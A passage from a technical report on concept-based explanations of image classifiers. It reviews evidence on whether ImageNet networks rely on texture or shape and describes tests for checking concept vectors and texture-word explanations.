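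A longer list may make matters worse when people don't share the names. Adding "nubbly" to a list that has "bumpy" gives the method two concept vectors that are probably close together, and small differences between the example images could decide which word it prints. DTD's builders avoided some of this by merging near-synonyms. Matthews and colleagues went much further, keeping one common, general word from each of the eleven groups. People are more likely to share such words, but the words are less specific. "Cracked" belongs to the group that "wrinkled" now stands for, so with this list the method would use "wrinkled" to explain the stone wall label.

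## Whether image classifiers decide by texture and material

The word "cracked" explains a prediction only if the classifier uses texture, even if everyone understands the word and it fits the picture. A well-known experiment from 2018 suggested that ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape, which would make texture words a natural way to explain them. More recent experiments suggest that networks rely more on shape for most classes, with some important exceptions.

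### Elephant skin on a cat

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tests convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One picture shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, and no kind of cat is among its top three answers.

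The team started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and clock. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. A program repainted the objects in the textures to make 1,280 combined pictures. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

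The score for shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match the picture's shape category or its texture category. If a network gives the shape's category for 200 pictures, the texture's category for 600, and some other category for 480, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
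| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

VGG-16, the network that Gu and Tresp explained with texture words, preferred texture most strongly.

This preference comes largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave shape answers 81% of the time. Ordinary ImageNet doesn't require a network to learn whole shapes. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

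Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, repainted photographs with DTD textures and compared the network's activations for pairs of pictures that shared either the object or the texture. They estimated that 692 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage encode texture and 349 encode shape, by which they mean only the silhouette. A method like Gu and Tresp's could therefore find plenty of texture in the late layers, but an encoded texture need not affect the class score.

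### Preferring a cue and needing it

A network that can recognise a cat equally well from its outline or its fur, but relies on the fur whenever the two conflict, has a shape bias of 0%. In an ordinary photograph the two agree, and the network would still recognise the cat from its outline if the fur were smoothed away. The explanation "cat, because furry" would mislead a reader who took it to mean that a shaved cat would get a different label.

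This is the main objection of Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. A forced choice between two cues measures which one the network prefers, while an explanation usually needs to say which one the network relies on. They also find three faults in the pictures and the procedure:

- The "textures" contain colours and pieces of shape. A boat repainted with a chair texture has recognisable parts of chairs on it.
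- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so there is more evidence for the texture's class.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the pictures are hard to recognise. People asked to name both categories in each picture got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. ImageNet networks that could answer with any of their 1,000 classes named the shape for 4% of the pictures and the texture for 21%. The bias score doesn't show how often a network is right, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

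The 2018 result is still good evidence that these networks respond strongly to local patterns, but it does not show how much their ordinary predictions depend on texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by weakening one cue in a photograph and recording how much accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently, and altered them in four ways:

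- To remove global shape, they cut the picture into a grid of three by three squares and shuffled the squares.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a grid of six by six, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels.
- To remove texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from written category names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The team tested twelve networks on the same pictures. The table shows how far accuracy fell for people and eight of the networks, as a share of their accuracy on the original photographs.

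| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 16.8% | 72.4% | 20.5% | 7.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 5.7% | 38.2% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| MobileNetV3 | 20.5% | 78.3% | 23.9% | 14.1% |
| EfficientNet | 13.0% | 76.0% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 5.1% | 35.3% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
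| ViT (vision transformer) | 7.0% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 7.6% | 28.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 4.1% | 24.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

Removing local shape hurt performance the most in every row. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training or newer designs can greatly reduce this dependence. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

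Texture still matters to the older networks. The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture, slightly more than it lost without global shape. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 lost an average of 38% without texture and 76% without local shape. The texture loss may be larger with all 1,000 classes because they are more alike (ImageNet has many breeds of dog), or because the photographs weren't chosen for being easy.

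The comparison between the two cues isn't quite fair, however. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling with the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. If they had removed equal amounts of each, the classifiers would probably still rely most on local shape, but the gap might be smaller.

Shuffling also creates straight edges between the squares. To measure their effect, the team drew the edges of a shuffled eight-by-eight grid over unshuffled photographs. These lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while shuffling reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines and 35% with shuffling. Some of the basic ResNet-50's apparent reliance on local shape is therefore sensitivity to the added lines.

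Newer networks may also be less affected by shuffling because their training resembles it. One popular training technique, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. Going by the training settings Burgert and colleagues list, the four networks trained without CutMix lost 58% to 78% of their accuracy when local shape was removed, while the eight trained with it lost 24% to 56%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between the training and the test may affect the results. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from using a wider range of cues and how much from training on pasted rectangles.

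### Photographs, medical images and aerial pictures

Burgert and colleagues compared fields by training or fine-tuning ResNet-50s on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial pictures. They adjusted the accuracies for random guessing, as Yeh and colleagues do in their completeness score.

For ordinary photographs, removing shape again did the most damage, and removing texture or colour did little. Classifying medical images depended less on shape and more on colour, except for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Texture mattered moderately for tissue slides and blood cells, but little for skin lesions and retinas. Removing texture from the aerial pictures caused a substantial loss in all five collections, and removing colour caused a noticeable one. The texture result makes sense because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns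 from above.

The networks for medical and aerial pictures had learned only from those pictures, but developers often start with a network already trained on ImageNet. When Burgert and colleagues did this for the aerial pictures, the losses from removing texture or colour fell by up to 20%, and the losses from removing shape rose by up to 7%. Two classifiers for the same aerial pictures may therefore rely on texture to different degrees.

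### Where local shape ends and texture begins

The conclusion that networks use local shape instead of texture depends on what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so one bottle is a shape but many bottles side by side are a texture. Burgert and colleagues also include repetitive patterns in their definition, but their filter mainly removes fine detail. Kim and colleagues define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of different sizes, and shape as geometric structure that doesn't repeat.

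A zebra's stripes are a texture under all three definitions. But they also have strong edges, which the bilateral filter is designed to keep, so a zebra with its "texture removed" is probably still striped. Many of the patterns that DTD adjectives describe would probably survive too, including "chequered", "polka-dotted", "honeycombed" and often "cracked". The filter would do more damage to fine surface detail, such as "flecked" or "fibrous" describes. A small loss after filtering is therefore weak evidence against "striped" as an explanation.

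Shuffling is more informative about bold, repeated patterns, because many of them survive inside the squares. Burgert and colleagues list some ImageNet classes that were unusually robust to shuffling, including corn, bookstall, spider's web, zebra, guacamole and stone wall. They describe these classes as relying little on local shape. A shuffled picture retains mostly texture and colour, and colour alone was almost useless in a further experiment on ordinary photographs. So the network probably recognises a stone wall largely by its surface, as Gu and Tresp's explanation requires, although this doesn't show that it relies on the cracks in particular.

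Kim and colleagues make a related criticism, that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for low-level texture. They also object that the method still relies on a ratio between cues. This objection seems less fair, because Burgert and colleagues report the loss for each cue separately.

Their own test measures shape and texture separately, without conflicting cues or shuffled photographs. It uses ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and dishrag. They reduce the objects in the shape classes to white outlines on black. For the texture classes, they cut patches from inside the object and rearrange them so that no outline remains. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking, so first place counts as 1 and second place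 as 1/2. The texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores.

ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the 2018 pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore agree with Burgert and colleagues that the network doesn't rely strongly on texture. But 0.49 means only that ResNet-50 recognises clocks from outlines about as well as it recognises strawberries from patches, and other classes could give a different number. Accuracy is more useful for explanations. On average, ImageNet's convolutional networks gave the correct class for 63% of the texture pictures, so texture alone is often enough to identify classes like these.

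### Which textures go with which classes

Whether texture matters to a class is a separate question from which texture word applies. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, ran all 5,640 DTD pictures through an ImageNet ResNet-50 and counted how often it assigned each class to pictures of each texture. The network classified 73.1% of "honeycombed" pictures as "honeycomb", 65.5% of "cobwebbed" ones as "spider web", 42.7% of "waffled" ones as "waffle iron" and 38.1% of "striped" ones as "zebra". Most connections are much weaker, and for 34 of the 47 textures, no class received even 20% of the pictures. "Velvet" is among the three most common answers for 19 textures, so it seems to be the network's usual answer for a flat patterned surface.

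Their results can be compared with Gu and Tresp's seven explanations:

| Gu and Tresp's prediction | Texture word | ResNet-50's most common answers for that texture |
|---|---|---|
| Stone wall | cracked | stone wall (15.8%), guillotine (7.4%), spider web (7.4%) |
| Water bottle | crystalline | plastic bag (19.3%), head cabbage (8.2%), honeycomb (6.8%) |
| Picket fence | grooved | radiator (11.5%), velvet (10.0%), doormat (8.4%) |
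| Bath towel | knitted | dishrag (33.1%), wool (23.9%), cardigan (18.8%) |
| Strawberry | bumpy | custard apple (7.3%), jackfruit (4.9%), spaghetti squash (4.7%) |
| Dalmatian | freckled | lipstick (10.4%), seat belt (8.3%), Band Aid (6.4%) |
| Streetcar | porous | French loaf (11.5%), honeycomb (4.9%), velvet (4.4%) |

Only the stone wall appears among the top answers for its own texture word. Even there, ResNet-152, a larger network, classified "cracked" pictures as "volcano" more often (10.3%) than as "stone wall" (7.7%). These results show that the connection between word and class is loose. "Knitted" at least leads to other cloth items and "bumpy" to other fruit, but the answers for "freckled" suggest that the network responded to human skin in the pictures, which has little to do with dalmatians. The results don't refute the other six explanations, because a texture can contribute to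 a class score without being enough to produce the answer, and because Gu and Tresp explained a different network, VGG16.

Some textures are connected to surprising classes. "Dotted" and "polka-dotted" pictures were most often classified as "bib", and Hoak and McDaniel found several polka-dotted bibs in ImageNet's training pictures. "Scaly" pictures were most often classified as "honeycomb", and no fish or reptile was among the top three answers. These results don't support an explanation such as "snake, because scaly", even though it would sound convincing.

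DTD's pictures are photographs of real things, which makes the high percentages weaker evidence. If some of the "striped" pictures show zebras, "zebra" is the correct answer for them. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) instead used 362,880 computer-generated pictures of 56 textures. The network again associated grids with window screens and "waffled" with waffle irons.

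They then assigned a texture to every ImageNet validation photograph and found that networks were up to 67% more accurate on photographs with the most common texture for their class. They take this as evidence that accurate predictions require the right texture, but the comparison is partly circular. Their method compares the network's output for a photograph with its typical output for each texture, and picks the most similar texture. If a network mistakes a dalmatian for a zebra, its output will resemble its output for stripes, so the method will probably label the photograph "striped". The error leads to a texture label that is unusual for dalmatians, and that label then appears to explain the error.

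When people chose from four textures, they agreed with the method's choice 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. So the labels contain some information about the pictures, but not enough to rule out the circularity. The same problem affects the claim that over 90% of the images in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks confidently misclassify, have the wrong texture for their class.

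### Material

None of these experiments tests material separately from texture. Repainting a cat with elephant skin changes both its pattern and its apparent material. A bilateral filter may remove the grain of wood but leave the large highlights that make metal look like metal. The closest result is that classifiers often label DTD pictures "velvet" or "wool", two ImageNet classes that are materials, but Hoak and McDaniel didn't check whether those pictures showed velvet or wool.

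A direct test would change only the material and keep the object and its pattern the same. Sharan and colleagues made suitable objects, with checkerboard patterns, from fabric, plastic and paper. Without such a test, the explanations "glass" for the water bottle and "metal" for the streetcar have less support than "cracked" for the stone wall.

### Where a texture word is a reasonable explanation

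Texture words are most believable for classes that a network still recognises after shuffling and that are strongly connected to a particular word. Zebras with "striped" and spider webs with "cobwebbed" meet both conditions. Stone walls clearly meet the first, but their connection to "cracked" is weak. Other classes, including bath towels, alligators, stingrays and the Chesapeake Bay retriever, lost unusually much accuracy when the filter removed fine detail. A surface word could suit these, but the right one might be "fluffy" or "leathery", which DTD doesn't have.

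For most other classes in ordinary photographs, a texture word is at best part of the explanation. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, 88% of ImageNet classes depended more on local shape than on texture. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the filter leaves a good deal of texture in the images. Even so, windows and wheels would be a better starting point for explaining "streetcar" than a texture word.

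Texture words are most promising for aerial pictures, although a vocabulary made for close-up surfaces may not suit housing estates and farmland. Medical image collections differ in how much they need texture words. Explaining a classifier of tissue slides may require words for both colour and texture, but Gu and Tresp's method could not produce reliable colour words even for ordinary photographs.

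## How concept-based explanations are checked

Even for a class that depends on texture, an explanation can be wrong in two ways. In "stone wall, because cracked", the vector labelled "cracked" may stand for something else, such as grey rock. Or it may stand for cracks, but the cracks had no effect on the prediction. Researchers have tests for both errors, but wrong explanations can pass some of them, so the tests need checking too.

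### Whether the vector stands for its word

A concept vector gets its name from its example images. If most of the pictures for "striped" show animals, the vector may partly represent animals, but it will still be called "striped". The significance test that Kim and colleagues use for TCAV wouldn't reveal this, because pictures of animals also differ from random ones.

One check is to repeat the analysis with different pictures of the same concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), did this for a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used two collections, ADE20k and Pascal, which are both part of Broden and have labels for objects and parts. The network stayed the same, but the explanations changed:

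- A simple method that predicts the network's answers from the labels explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal.
- Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units. One unit was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.
- For 32 concepts that are fairly common in the two collections, the two TCAV vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

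Ramaswamy and colleagues report that a unit's score for the other collection's word was usually below Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. This suggests that the two labels are usually not both right, as they would be if a unit responded to both pool tables and horses.

The TCAV result is harder to interpret because the vectors worked well as detectors. On average, they ranked a picture with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But two good detectors can point in different directions. Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations are (1, 1) for every picture with a ceiling and (0, 0) for every other picture. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both detect ceilings perfectly, but their cosine similarity is 0. If the weights for a class are (2, −1), moving the activations along the first vector raises the class score and moving them along the second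 lowers it. Depending on the vector, the TCAV result would be that ceilings always count for the class or that they never do.

Low similarity shows that a vector's accuracy as a detector is not enough to make its TCAV score trustworthy, but it doesn't prove that either vector has the wrong name.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the differences arise because the collections contain different mixtures of pictures. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend example images that resemble the network's training pictures. This advice is hard to follow for texture words, because DTD's frame-filling textures don't closely resemble ImageNet's photographs of objects. Replacing photographs with generated pictures also changes the vectors, and deliberately altered example images can distort the scores.

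The same check would be easy to run for materials. FMD and MINC both contain photographs of wood, glass and metal, so one could build each vector once from each dataset and see whether the picket fence is still described as "wood".

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They reason that if a network recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs, it should first have learned to recognise bathtubs.

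To test this, they trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of an ImageNet ResNet18 and measured its average precision, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird collection, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. Interpretable Basis Decomposition explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, with five concepts that were all harder to learn: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

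The figures are a useful warning, but the rule is too strict, because a network can combine several weak clues into a more reliable one. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms better than it recognises anything in them. The comparison may also favour the classes, because the scene network probably had far more training pictures per class than the linear classifiers had per concept.

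If a linear classifier can't detect a concept in a layer's activations, the concept's vector has no clear meaning in that layer, even if the network uses the concept in some other form. This is another reason to distrust "porous" as an explanation, since even detectors built for DTD had trouble with it.

### Vectors that mix concepts

With photographs, it is hard to know which properties a vector encodes, so Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) created their own dataset of pictures, Elements, for *Explaining Explainability*. Each picture contains several small shapes whose colour, texture, size and position the researchers control.

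Researchers trained networks on different versions of a dataset of coloured, textured shapes and used TCAV to explain the class "striped triangles". In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, and only "stripes" and "triangle" received high scores across several layers, as they should. In the second version, only triangles could be red, and "red" received a high score too.

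The vector for "red" had become partly a vector for "triangle", which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In a third version, where red and triangles always occurred together, the vectors for the two concepts were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

They consider the high score for "red" misleading, because the label depends only on stripes and shape, and the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. This result shows that the network didn't need red, but it doesn't quite show that the network didn't use it. In the second version, any red striped shape is a striped triangle, so counting red as extra evidence would never have caused a mistake. Measuring the class score after recolouring a striped square red, a combination missing from the training pictures, would show whether the network uses red.

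Mutually exclusive concepts can also be entangled. The vectors for colours that couldn't occur together often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". If the same happens with textures, "cracked" could score highly for "stone wall" partly because smooth or knitted surfaces count against that class.

### Vectors that depend on the layer or the position

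An analyst also has to choose a layer, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose v is the vector for a concept in one layer, u is its vector in a later layer, and f is the computation between them. The two vectors have the same effect on every picture only if

f(a + v) = f(a) + u

for all activations a. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to have the form

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,

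where M is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector, and g repeats itself with every step of v, so that g(a + v) = g(a). Then f(a + v) is f(a) + Mv, and u is Mv. A real network is very unlikely to repeat itself in steps of exactly the size and direction of a concept vector, so the vectors for "striped" in two layers will normally test somewhat different things.

In an ImageNet ResNet-50, the vectors for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested. But the TCAV scores in one late layer suggested that stripes raise the model's scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while those in earlier layers suggested no effect.

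To measure how common such conflicts are, they compute

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|,

where p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. The value is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they are evenly split. With four layers split three to one, it is |2(0.75 − 0.5)| = 0.5. For 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50, the average was 0.868, but 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower. Most results therefore don't depend much on the layer, but an analyst who tests only one can't tell which ones do. Gu and Tresp's explanations all come from a single layer.

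A concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. If stripes appear only on the left, the vector will represent stripes on the left. DTD images mostly don't have this problem, because their textures fill the frame.

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random pictures as the contrast, the vectors for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. With pictures of lesions that lacked the concept, they were 60–75% accurate, but with this second contrast, concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often had the most similar vectors. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors gave meaningful scores.

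Yet the scores had looked convincing, because irregular features counted towards "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect, and many results agreed across layers. Without checking the vectors themselves, an analyst could have reported that the network judges malignancy by the same features as a dermatologist.

### How many words a reader can check

Readers can catch some errors by comparing the words with the picture, if there aren't too many words. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 paid online workers. Some marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were in a picture, then used the resulting class scores to guess which of four classes the network had predicted. Others saw ten example pictures for each class instead.

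| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not asked | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Concepts helped little, if at all. Results varied so much between participants that the gap between 60.0% and 64.8% could easily be chance.

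Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend an upper limit of 32. This limit reflects preference more than ability, since people guessed about as well with 32 concepts as with eight. It applies to the number of words a reader sees, not to the size of the vocabulary they are chosen from. Gu and Tresp's explanations are easy to read because they contain only two words, even though the vocabulary has 57.

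### Removing and inserting a concept

A valid concept vector doesn't show that the concept affected the prediction. The most direct test is to change the evidence for the concept and measure how the class score changes. A removal test takes the concept away and keeps everything else. An insertion test starts with nothing, or with a blank picture, and adds only the concept.

If v is a concept vector of length 1, the part of the activations a that lies along it is (a · v)v. Removal leaves a − (a · v)v, and insertion leaves (a · v)v. In the toy layer from the start of the report, the picture was (3, 4, 0), the weights for "stone wall" were (−3, 4, 0) and "cracked", scaled to length 1, was (0.8, 0.6, 0). The tests give:

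| Activations | Values | Score for "stone wall" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4, 0) | 7 |
| "Cracked" removed | (−0.84, 1.12, 0) | 7 |
| Only "cracked" inserted | (3.84, 2.88, 0) | 0 |

Removing "cracked" doesn't lower the "stone wall" score, and inserting "cracked" alone doesn't produce one. Both tests correctly reject the explanation "stone wall, because cracked", although the cosine similarity between the picture and "cracked" is 0.96.

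The two tests can disagree, and the disagreement is informative. Suppose a network may use cracks, mortar lines or both to recognise a stone wall, and a picture shows both:

| What the network requires | Remove the cracks | Insert only the cracks |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks or mortar lines | still "stone wall" | "stone wall" |
| Cracks and mortar lines | no longer "stone wall" | not "stone wall" |
| Mortar lines only | still "stone wall" | not "stone wall" |

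A removal test alone would give the same result for the first and third networks, so it would not reveal the role of the cracks, and an insertion test alone would give the same result for the second and third. Completeness, described earlier, is in effect an insertion test for a whole set of concepts.

Removal tests may change the score only because they give the later layers values unlike any in training. In the toy example, the first activation became −0.84, which a layer that replaces negative results with zero can never produce. Covering part of a photograph with grey causes the same problem. Kuroki and Yamasaki partly avoid the problem by replacing a channel's value with the average over all channels in the layer. The average is still an artificial input, though probably a milder one than zero or a negative value.

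A removal test needs a control. Removing "cracked" should change the score more than removing another texture or a random direction of the same size. Gu and Tresp made this kind of comparison by shuffling the marks for a class, but they tested no texture words.

Entanglement also affects these tests. If the vector for "cracked" partly stands for grey rock, removing it also removes some of the grey rock, and it is unclear which loss lowered the score. Changing the photograph itself is better in principle, because people can see exactly what changed. But texture is difficult to edit because, unlike a part such as a streetcar's wheels, it can't be covered without covering the whole vehicle.

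### Networks with a known cause

The strictest way to check an explanation method is to build a known right answer into the test data. Researchers did this with the captions for TCAV, the coloured tags for Visual-TCAV, and the matched skin lesions.

Nicolson and colleagues compare several such datasets. One was made by pasting objects into photographs of scenes, which keeps the pictures realistic but makes it harder to establish how the concepts actually relate to the classes. Another, CLEVR, contains computer-generated pictures of solid shapes. Each picture takes about four seconds to make, so 1,000 take about an hour, whereas Elements produces 1,000 in four seconds. Two other collections control shape, colour and texture but have only one large object in each picture. When there are several objects, a network can't identify a striped triangle just by finding stripes somewhere and a triangle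 somewhere else.

The people who build such a dataset know which properties determine the label, but not necessarily which ones the network learned, as the red triangles show. High accuracy helps identify those only if every shortcut would lead to mistakes on the test pictures.

The coloured triangles in Elements are also simpler than ImageNet's photographs of dalmatians. A method that fails on Elements is unlikely to do better on ImageNet, but one that succeeds may still fail on ImageNet, where concepts are vaguer and overlap more.

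For ordinary photographs, there are no true contributions to check a method's results against. Kuroki and Yamasaki say this about their own method and judge its contributions by looking at examples. Anyone can read every weight in VGG16, but the weights belong to units, not words. How much of a score belongs to "spotted" therefore depends on which vector represents "spotted" and on how one divides the evidence it shares with "black and white".

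A known-cause test for texture words would be fairly simple to build. One could paint DTD textures onto plain shapes, then train one network to classify the pictures by texture and another to classify them by shape. A faithful method should give texture words only for the first network, but Gu and Tresp's method would give a texture word for both.

### Scores that don't notice wrong labels

Researchers usually summarise how well a word fits a unit or vector in a single number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such measures. It treats each as a comparison between how strongly a unit responds to each picture and whether the word applies to that picture. A unit can also be a direction in a layer, so the paper covers concept vectors too.

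One example is a unit that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a word is scored by the share of the pictures activating the unit that match it, "pet" and "animal" both get perfect scores. If it is scored by the share of the pictures matching it that activate the unit, "pet", "dog" and "cat" all get perfect scores. Of these four words, only "pet" gets a perfect score on IoU, the overlap measure used by Network Dissection.

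Oikarinen and colleagues turn this into two tests for any score. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, making the concept too narrow, and the extra labels test adds labels that don't belong, making it too broad. A sound score should fall clearly in both tests.

A larger example shows how some common scores behave. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for exactly the 100 striped pictures in a collection of 10,000, and 0 for all the others:

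| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels deleted | 100 wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating pictures that have the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of labelled pictures that activate the unit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean activation with the label minus mean without it | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| AUC, for predicting from the label whether the unit is active | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

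AUC is the chance that the label ranks an activating picture above a non-activating one, counting ties as half. It barely changes when half the "striped" labels are wrong, because the 100 mislabeled pictures are a small share of the 9,900 that aren't striped. The difference in means hardly changes when labels are deleted, for a similar reason. Most texture words apply to only a small share of photographs, so both measures normally have this weakness.

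Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and AUPRC. The last two combine the first two rows of the table in different ways. Cosine similarity here compares a unit's responses with a word's labels over a whole collection. Gu and Tresp instead use the similarity between one picture and one word, so this result isn't evidence for their method.

Some of the evidence in earlier sections relies on scores that fail to detect labels that are too broad. People who rated Network Dissection's labels saw only the patches that activated a unit most, so their ratings measure only the first row of the table. Gu and Tresp's retrieved pictures have the same problem. If the vector for "wood" responded only to wooden fences, all the closest pictures would still show wood.

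Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, and even a score that passes measures only what activates a unit.

### Checking on pictures that were set aside

A rule found by searching through many possibilities will often fit the pictures used in the search just by luck. The usual remedy is to set some pictures aside and test the rule on those.

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) did this on a large scale in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*. They cut small patches from photographs of crops and weeds and measured each patch's texture, edges and other properties. For each unit, a program searched 70% of the patches for a rule, such as "this texture measure lies between 0.105 and 0.150", that separated strong activations from weak ones. They then tested the rule on the other 30%.

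A rule had to pass two requirements. The unit's activations had to be significantly higher for the patches that satisfied the rule, at the 5% level. The difference also had to be at least moderate by a measure called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(higher) − P(lower),

where the probabilities refer to a random patch that satisfies the rule, compared with a random patch that doesn't. The minimum was 0.33, which means that the patch satisfying the rule has the higher activation in about two thirds of pairs, if there are no ties.

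Of the 48,013 rules tested, 22,332 showed a significant difference and 13,164 (27.4%) met both requirements. Dalal and colleagues apply the 5% level to each test separately, so about 2,400 significant results could arise by chance. The actual number is far larger, which suggests that many of the associations are real. Still, almost three quarters of the rules failed at least one requirement, even though each was the program's best rule for its unit and type of measure.

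The interval boundaries were set using the smallest and largest values over all the patches, including those set aside. This small data leak probably had little effect on the results.

The share of rules that passed fell from 40.2% in the middle layers to 12.0% in the deepest ones. Part of the drop may come from testing different measures at different depths. But one family of texture measures, which includes coarseness and contrast, appeared at all three depths, and its rate also fell, from 55.2% to 33.6%. Simple descriptions of texture seem to suit a network's middle layers better than the late layers that Gu and Tresp use.

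Even a rule that passes is only an association, and Dalal and colleagues say that it doesn't establish what influences a classification. Still, this kind of check would take almost no effort for texture words. DTD has 120 pictures per word, so one could build each vector from 84 of them and test it on the other 36.

### Models as judges

People can also judge whole explanations, but this is slow. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) automates the judging with models that take both pictures and text.

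In the first part of one study, people compared explanations from three concept bottleneck models, two at a time, for 300 pictures of birds, objects and scenes. Each comparison showed the picture, its true class, and each model's prediction with up to five concepts and their weights. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons, either choosing one explanation or calling the two equally good or equally bad. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the comparisons, and 12.1% had no majority, so people don't share a clear standard for a good explanation.

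Five small models then scored each explanation separately from 1 to 9, and Karadag and colleagues added up the scores.

| Comparisons | Agreement with people | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred one explanation | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| The same, with all three people agreeing | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Including ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |

The judges agree with people clearly more often than a random ranking would. But the 70.7% figure is probably a little too high, because Karadag and colleagues tried several scales and ways of combining the judges, then used the same human answers to pick the best one. With ties included, the best single judge scored 57.5%, slightly better than all five together.

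Asking a model to compare two explanations worked less well. Swapping their order changed the model's choice in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. Scoring each explanation separately avoids this order effect.

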